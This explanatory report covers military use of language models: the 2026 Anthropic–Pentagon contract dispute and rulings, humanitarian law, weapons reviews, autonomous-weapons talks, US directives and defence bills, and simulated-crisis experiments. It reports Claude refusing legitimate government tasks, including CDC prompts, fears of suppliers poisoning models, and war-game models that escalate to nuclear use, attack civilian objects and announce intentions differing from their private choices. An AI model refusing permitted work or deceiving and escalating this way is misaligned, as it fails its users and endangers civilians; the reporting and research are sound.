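A contract between a defence ministry and an AI company can also limit how the ministry uses the company's model. Such limits matter most in the United States, where few laws restrict how the armed forces use LLMs. The contracts are mostly secret, but in 2026 a dispute over two restrictions on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, led to two lawsuits. The court documents show how these limits work and what can happen when a government rejects them.

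### What a supplier can see and stop

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. By January 2026, the policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.

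Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. Monitoring software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene in the civilian version of Claude, but in Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic must train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The court therefore called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

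If Pentagon staff had broken the policy, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a partner company, a leak or the news. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the armed forces had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have violated the company's two restrictions. Even with proof of a breach, Anthropic would have had to complain, sue, end the contract or withhold later models, and the copy on the Pentagon's servers would have kept working in the meantime.

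A supplier has more power before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain tasks. These refusals work even if nobody at the company is monitoring the model, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the civilian version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

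Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, the Pentagon had a good reason to want different terms, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's answer. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

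### From the January memorandum to the ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 extended the demand to all contracts for AI services, which had to include "any lawful use" language (Department of War, 2026). Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy* gives the deadline as 180 days. The strategy also set up a board that can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). Together, these two measures would leave the law as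 the main restraint on the Pentagon's use of AI.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government contracts on security grounds. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later observed that these threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

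Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

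Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had written the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Pentagon regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating with the supplier.

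### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon made its designations under two procurement laws with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It filed in separate courts because the 2018 law sends such cases directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
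| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or manipulate information technology |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |

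In March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation while the case continued. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that after these rulings, contractors could use Claude for other customers but not in their Pentagon work, and civilian agencies could keep using it.

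In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. By then the Pentagon no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but feared that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same, and that nothing in the record suggested Anthropic would.

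The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on much the same facts in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the central finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

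The different wording explains part of the disagreement. A supplier who is not an adversary can still be "any person", and "manipulate" can cover changes that a supplier makes openly. But the courts also read the evidence differently. The CDC's problem involved the civilian version of Claude, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had talked with a software vendor and questioned a use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

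Lin's account of the facts is more convincing, because a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections and offer to help the customer switch suppliers. The majority's stronger argument is that the Pentagon cannot fully predict what a new model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Testing can miss a hidden change, but this is a reason to distrust every supplier's model, not just Claude.

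The ruling could therefore affect other companies. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, ordinary safety training could make any LLM developer a supply chain risk. CCIA, an industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat.

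On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

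The Pentagon has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's products, the BBC reported on 5 October. The original target was the end of August, but Claude was part of many systems, including the Maven Smart System, a data platform for analysing intelligence (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if Anthropic wins before the full court, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

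### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). All three companies accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" standard. xAI did so in February 2026 and announced no exceptions.

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and then published extracts. The contract permits the use of OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, it would keep control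 of its safety software, and its engineers with security clearance would stay involved.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Google's contract with the Pentagon allowed it to use the company's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

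Anthropic's terms would have prohibited two uses even where the law allowed them. OpenAI's clause on weapons mostly repeats limits the Pentagon already had to follow, and Google's wording reads more like a statement of intent than a ban. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". That may be too harsh. If OpenAI controls the safety software, it could detect or block some misuse, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI would then have weaker terms than Anthropic's but better means of enforcing them. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the full contract and how the software works on classified networks.

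### Who should decide

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a more measured case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because, if every supplier could choose which lawful missions its products supported, unelected executives would make part of the country's defence policy.

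Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A government's right to make military decisions does not oblige companies to supply it on any terms, but a company that refuses its terms has no right to a contract. The Pentagon therefore had good grounds for replacing Claude, but much weaker grounds for trying to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

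"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Many American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policies, which a defence secretary can change, and government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret. The government therefore has considerable power over what the contract allows it to do.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its restrictions. It said it restricted lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet carry it out reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. A developer can help judge this because it has seen how its model fails in testing, but the Pentagon also tests models and knows more about the conditions in which it will use them. The objection could disappear as models improve, so it is a better argument for a restriction with a review date than for a permanent one.

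The argument about surveillance is that the law has not caught up with AI. Government agencies can legally buy some personal data, such as location records, and LLMs make that data far easier to search. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The legal gap would matter more as models improved. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but one company's refusal cannot close the gap while other companies supply similar models.

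### Contracts as a substitute for law

The Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months of the ban. Anthropic's restrictions delayed the Pentagon's plans and cost it money, but did not stop it from using other LLMs for the same tasks. A contract binds only its parties, so when one supplier insists on a limit, its rivals can win the work by not requiring it. A statute that applied to all suppliers would remove this advantage.

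Insisting on a limit can also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller company might have given in. Companies can also change their own policies without a legislature's approval. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

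Usage terms, like procurement contracts, do little for the people a model harms, because those people usually cannot enforce them. They may never learn of a breach, and the supplier may not either. A law could require logs and let inspectors with security clearance read them, which would reveal breaches that stricter contract wording would leave undetected.

Contracts still have some advantages over legislation. The parties can revise their terms for a new model in weeks, while Congress may take years, and a contract can include technical detail that would quickly become outdated in a statute. For example, a developer can warn that its model confuses certain kinds of vehicles and require human checks until a later version performs better. Such terms work best when both sides want the model to be reliable, and less well when the customer wants to do something the supplier considers wrong.

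The September ruling makes the second kind of limit harder to keep. Unless the full court overturns it, a supplier that refuses a term the Pentagon considers essential risks losing its own Pentagon contract and its subcontracts with other Pentagon suppliers. Few suppliers are likely to take that risk for a restriction they cannot enforce.

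## The rules that govern military AI instead

Because contracts are a weak restraint, limits on military AI depend mainly on international law and armed forces' own rules. Recital 24 of the AI Act describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, including systems not involved in lethal force.

### What humanitarian law requires

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, including every EU member state. The United States, Israel and India have not joined, but largely the same rules apply to them under customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states.

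Suppose an army uses an LLM to search field reports, and the model flags a warehouse as a possible ammunition store. Under the rule of distinction, the army may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian property. The warehouse is a military objective if it is full of ammunition, but not if it is full of grain for the local population. When officers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must presume so.

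The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If families live next to an ammunition warehouse, the commander has to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the ammunition. Software can estimate the number of deaths, but the law has no formula for deciding whether that number is excessive.

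The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so an officer who has time to check a recent drone image would probably break this rule by relying on the LLM's summary alone, while an officer under fire might not.

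These rules apply to every weapon, old or new, and commanders who deliberately break them can go to prison. But courts judge a decision by the information reasonably available at the time, and the rules set no minimum accuracy for software. If an LLM generates a false sighting and an officer reasonably believes it, civilians can die without anyone having committed a war crime. For civilian products, by contrast, the AI Act requires the provider to find and reduce such errors before the sale.

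### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Humanitarian law does have one duty that applies before a weapon is in use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, but a typical review has five steps:

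1. The reviewers decide whether the item is a weapon, a means of warfare (equipment for fighting) or a method of warfare (a way of using it).
2. They check whether a treaty bans or restricts that kind of weapon, as one does for blinding lasers.
3. They apply the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering or if forces cannot direct it at a specific military target.
4. They compare the expected use with test results, for instance on how often a guidance system misses.
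5. They approve the weapon, reject it or approve it on conditions, such as using it only where there are no civilians.

Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through military lawyers who consult engineers and doctors. A state that buys a weapon abroad must decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful, even if the seller's government has already approved it. Sweden and the United States have conducted reviews since 1974. The United States does so as a matter of policy because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has long urged more states to set up a review procedure, since few have confirmed that they have one.

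States carry out weapons reviews themselves. No outside body approves the results, and states don't have to publish them. Most providers also carry out the AI Act's conformity assessment themselves, but under the Act an authority can demand a provider's file and take an unsafe product off the market. No international authority can demand the file from a state's weapons review or take an unsafe weapon out of service.

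An LLM that supports military decisions may never receive even this review, because the reviewers may decide at the first step that it is not a means or method of warfare. A planning tool that summarises reports and suggests fuel routes injures nobody, so a ministry can reasonably treat it as office software. If officers later ask it to rank possible targets, it becomes part of how the army attacks, and there is a good argument that it is then a means or method of warfare. But the army has bought nothing new, so lawyers might never hear of the change.

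The technology also makes reviews harder. Reviewers need an expected use to test against, but a general-purpose model has hundreds. A missile's test results remain valid for years, but an LLM's supplier may replace the model every few months, so its results may describe a version the army no longer uses. States have not agreed how large a change requires a new review.

A ministry could partly solve this by reviewing tasks instead of models. For example, its lawyers could approve the task of "ranking targets for an officer to check", provided the officer sees the original reports and engineers repeat a fixed set of tests on each new version of the model. Article 36 permits this but does not clearly require it.

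### What the high-risk list covers and humanitarian law does not

The AI Act's Annex III lists eight areas in which civilian AI can be high-risk. For each area, the table gives a military use and the nearest protection in humanitarian law.

| Area in Annex III | Comparable military use | Nearest rule in humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising faces at a checkpoint | The duty to verify targets, but only if an attack follows |
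| Critical infrastructure | Controlling a base's power supply | None on the safety of an army's own systems |
| Education and training | Grading officer cadets | None |
| Employment | Ranking recruits or choosing whom to promote | None |
| Essential services | Deciding which wounded people to treat first | Only medical reasons can justify priority |
| Law enforcement | Assessing whether a detainee is a threat | Limits on internment of civilians, with a right of appeal |
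| Migration and borders | Screening people at a frontier in peacetime | None, because there is no armed conflict |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a military court assess evidence | Fair trial guarantees |

Humanitarian law has some equivalent for four of the eight areas in Annex III and none for the other four. The equivalent rules do not mention software. The guarantee for wounded people is arguably stricter than the Act, because it permits only one ground for a decision. Annex III does not mention the choice of targets, which humanitarian law covers most extensively.

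Humanitarian law has even fewer counterparts to the duties that follow from a high-risk classification. A weapons review roughly corresponds to the conformity assessment, and the duty of precaution covers part of what the Act calls risk management. The rules on attacks are an indirect equivalent of human oversight, since they are addressed to the people who plan and decide on attacks. Humanitarian law does not require representative training data, automatic logs, a declared level of accuracy or an entry in a register. The lack of a logging requirement may matter most in practice, because investigators need a record of what an officer saw to determine whether the officer checked a target.

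Recital 24's reasoning is therefore convincing for weapons but not for personnel software. Other law partly fills the gap. In 2000, in a case brought by Tanja Kreil, the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany had broken EU rules on equal treatment at work by excluding women from almost all armed posts in its forces. A woman wrongly rejected by an army's recruitment software may have a claim on the same basis. But the judgment also shows that EU law can regulate how an army hires without interfering in how it fights, which undermines the case for exempting recruitment software.

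### The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing for more than a decade whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

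At the Convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought negotiations on a binding protocol but did not get them. Jurist reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. The parties will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

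The United States and Russia both opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and the draft no longer contained either by half past three.

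Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Because the meetings were closed, some of this account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But the result fits the account, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a softened agreement that commits nobody to binding rules.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports a count taken halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test than the title suggests. Even by that test, most governments wanted to go further than the conference did.

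Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The experts do now have a deadline and a text to produce, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Its criticism seems justified, because the states that prevented a binding mandate in 2026 can do the same in 2028.

Russia's legal argument should be judged separately from its bad negotiating record. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use among civilians, and a new treaty would not change that. But existing law does not settle how long a machine may search for targets, or over how large an area, before a person must check again. One army could allow ten minutes and another ten days, and both could claim to comply. A treaty could set such limits, though outsiders would find it hard to verify what a weapon's software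 does.

Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty will have to pursue it outside the Convention. Governments did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, after the Convention failed to produce one. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. In 2025, five European countries near Russia decided to leave it, citing the Russian threat. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would probably face the same pressure in a crisis.

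### Weapons that decide and software that advises

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect most military uses of LLMs. The UN guidance that Jurist cites defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If an LLM recommends a target and an officer approves it, a human has intervened, even if the officer spent only five seconds on the decision.

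*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper by AI researchers, proposes defining the weapons that need new rules by how modern AI behaves within them, and includes AI that advises as well as AI that decides. The researchers' reason is that existing frameworks treat old and new forms of autonomy alike. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles follows fixed rules that engineers can examine, but a drone that recognises vehicles with a trained model can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, especially in places unlike those in its training data.

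The proposal also warns of unintended escalation between armed forces and the gradual loss of human oversight. The researchers argue that general policy statements cannot deal with these problems, and that people who understand how the models behave should take part in every stage of regulation. For example, a rule requiring testing "in realistic conditions" means little until someone specifies how much the test terrain must differ from the training data.

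This approach fits LLMs better than the UN definition does, because a wrong recommendation is still dangerous after an officer clicks to approve it. But a definition that includes advice could also cover much ordinary staff work, and governments that refused to negotiate over fully autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept it. The technical parts of the proposal may be more likely to be adopted in national test procedures, which need no international agreement.

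### Voluntary international commitments

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than fifty countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspections or penalties.

On paper, the Declaration is closer to the AI Act than humanitarian law is. Endorsing states agree that they should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, document their data sources and methods so that others can audit them, reduce unintended bias, train users, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The US government presented it as covering decision-support and personnel software as well as weapons. An army that followed it fully would take much of the care with an LLM for ranking recruits that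 the Act requires of a hospital using one to rank job applicants. But a rejected recruit could not rely on the Declaration in court.

Governments have also met at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support has shrunk as the commitments have become more specific, although none was binding.

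The United States and China have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. That excludes the most dangerous form of automation, but it leaves open whether AI may analyse the warnings a president would act on. An LLM that wrongly summarised radar reports could contribute to a disastrous decision even with a human formally in control.

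### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the most detailed published national policy on autonomous weapons. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the directive does not require manual control. A person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. The Pentagon has described its policy more strongly, saying in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this if "in the loop" means approving each target.

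The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials at two points:

- Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.
- Before the armed forces deploy it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman must approve it again.

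Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive also requires safeguards in the weapons themselves. According to a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within geographical limits, can be stopped, and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

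This procedure involves more senior people than a review under Article 36 and covers more questions, since officials consider whether a weapon is reliable as well as whether it would be legal. But the directive applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't cover an LLM that only advises planners. It is also a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire as well as civilian harm. His warning is a useful reply to the argument that safeguards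 only slow an army down, since unreliable weapons can kill the army's own soldiers. Annual reviews are sensible in principle because the technology changes quickly, but they also give each administration a chance every year to loosen the rules.

### What Congress requires the Pentagon to report

Congress has so far mostly asked for information about the directive instead of writing its own limits. It makes these requests in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Basumallik and colleagues describe three such requirements. The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The next year's act added annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reasons, a description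 of the weapon and the expected duration.

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can add a classified annex. This is more open than the practice in most countries, and it answers part of the argument that military AI is too secret to supervise. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected. A temporary exception could therefore become permanent with only one notice.

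The 2026 act also has a provision that covers LLMs. It requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, documentation, testing and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. This is the nearest American equivalent to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it applies whether or not the software is a weapon.

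Its definition of a major system is weak because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. A chatbot that thousands of staff use for letters and summaries would qualify, but a targeting tool that forty analysts use might not, even though its mistakes could do far more damage. Congress also set no minimum level of performance, so the Pentagon can decide what counts as passing.

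A separate provision requires a security framework for military AI that covers contractors and deals with data poisoning and tampering by enemies. The Pentagon must balance those protections against the risks of delay. It seems likely to favor speed, since Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

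In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put the directive's standard into law and add to it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements in the committee's draft:

- Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and commanders and operators must keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.
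- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control if it fails.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets.
- The Pentagon must maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No one may use AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check systems under realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might not be able to test many systems properly.

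The records and the repository would add the most. A general duty of human judgment is hard to enforce because nobody has defined the appropriate level. Investigators can use a record of why a system selected a building to assess whether the officer who approved the strike had good reason to. But a record of an LLM's "logic" may be misleading, since a model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A log of the prompts, the documents it retrieved and the version in use would be more reliable evidence.

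The committee set out to restrict particular uses of military AI rather than the technology in general. Its draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The ban on nuclear launch decisions by AI does not cover its use to select nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to prohibit. Other Democratic bills had more specific protections against domestic surveillance. Basumallik and colleagues write that the draft does not mention the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the waivers could continue.

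The House bill took a lighter approach. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify which commander or operator authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. This could help after an accident, when it might otherwise be unclear whether the officer, the programmer or the supplier was responsible. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so both chambers had some version of an incident system.

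The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December without comment on AI. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain separate sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones, and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. None of the headings in these titles refers to human judgment, targeting records, an incident repository or nuclear launch.

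Those headings do not show whether negotiators kept the Senate committee's framework. General rules are more likely to be in a later title, on cyberspace, where the House had put its own provisions on autonomous systems and AI incidents. The committee's main requirements remain proposals until Congress passes a bill that contains them and the president signs it. The reporting duties in the earlier acts are already law. They require the Pentagon to tell Congress which lethal autonomous weapons it approves, but not how its officers use a language model to choose what those weapons attack.

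## What tests and wars show about language models in military use

Most public evidence about how LLMs perform in military work comes from experiments in which models manage an imaginary crisis, and from press reports about real wars.

### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that much later work builds on. In each run, copies of one LLM played eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each scenario ten times per model. The three scenarios were an invasion, a cyberattack and a world with no initial crisis.

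All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most violent. OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions or avoid harm, and an army would be unlikely to use it. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted this design to the choice of targets, with 90 simulations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Choosing targets is closer to what armies use software for than deciding whether to start a war. All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations, with violation rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. But the models could choose civilian targets only because the simulation included them as options, so the rates do not predict how often a real tool would suggest one.

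*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe action.

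The table shows how often each model reached four levels of nuclear escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for all-out war include accidents as well as deliberate choices. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times through a simulated accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. Each model seems to have only 14 results, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single result changes a percentage by about seven points.

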